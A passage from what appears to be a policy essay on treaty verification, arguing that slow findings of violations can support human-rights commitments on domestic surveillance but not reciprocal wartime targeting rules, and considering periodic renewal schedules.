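Whether this matters to other states depends on why they keep the rule. States don't keep human rights treaties in exchange for restraint by others. If another country tortures its prisoners, France gains nothing by torturing its own, so it can wait years for a finding without being worse off. The same is mostly true of domestic surveillance. A government that stops monitoring its own population gives up some power over its citizens, but it does not become easier for a rival to defeat. Slow findings can support that half of the use clause, as far as they can support any human rights treaty, because no party has to decide every month whether to keep complying.

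Targeting rules are different because commanders will keep to them only while they think the enemy does too. An army that has an officer study every name on a target list will attack fewer people each day than one that approves lists unread, and its commanders may believe they are losing the war because of it. The quickest formal inquiry described here took almost a year, longer than some wars, and an army that suspects cheating in the first week will act on its suspicion.

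Late findings would still have some uses. They could support prosecutions, or a decision by other states to stop selling chips and cameras to the police force responsible. Drafters could also allow for the delay, for instance by having the parties decide every five years whether to renew their commitments, so that a finding that took three or four years could inform the next decision. Governments might accept such a schedule in peacetime, when a rival's violation does them little harm before the next decision, but an army at war cannot wait five years to decide how to choose its targets.
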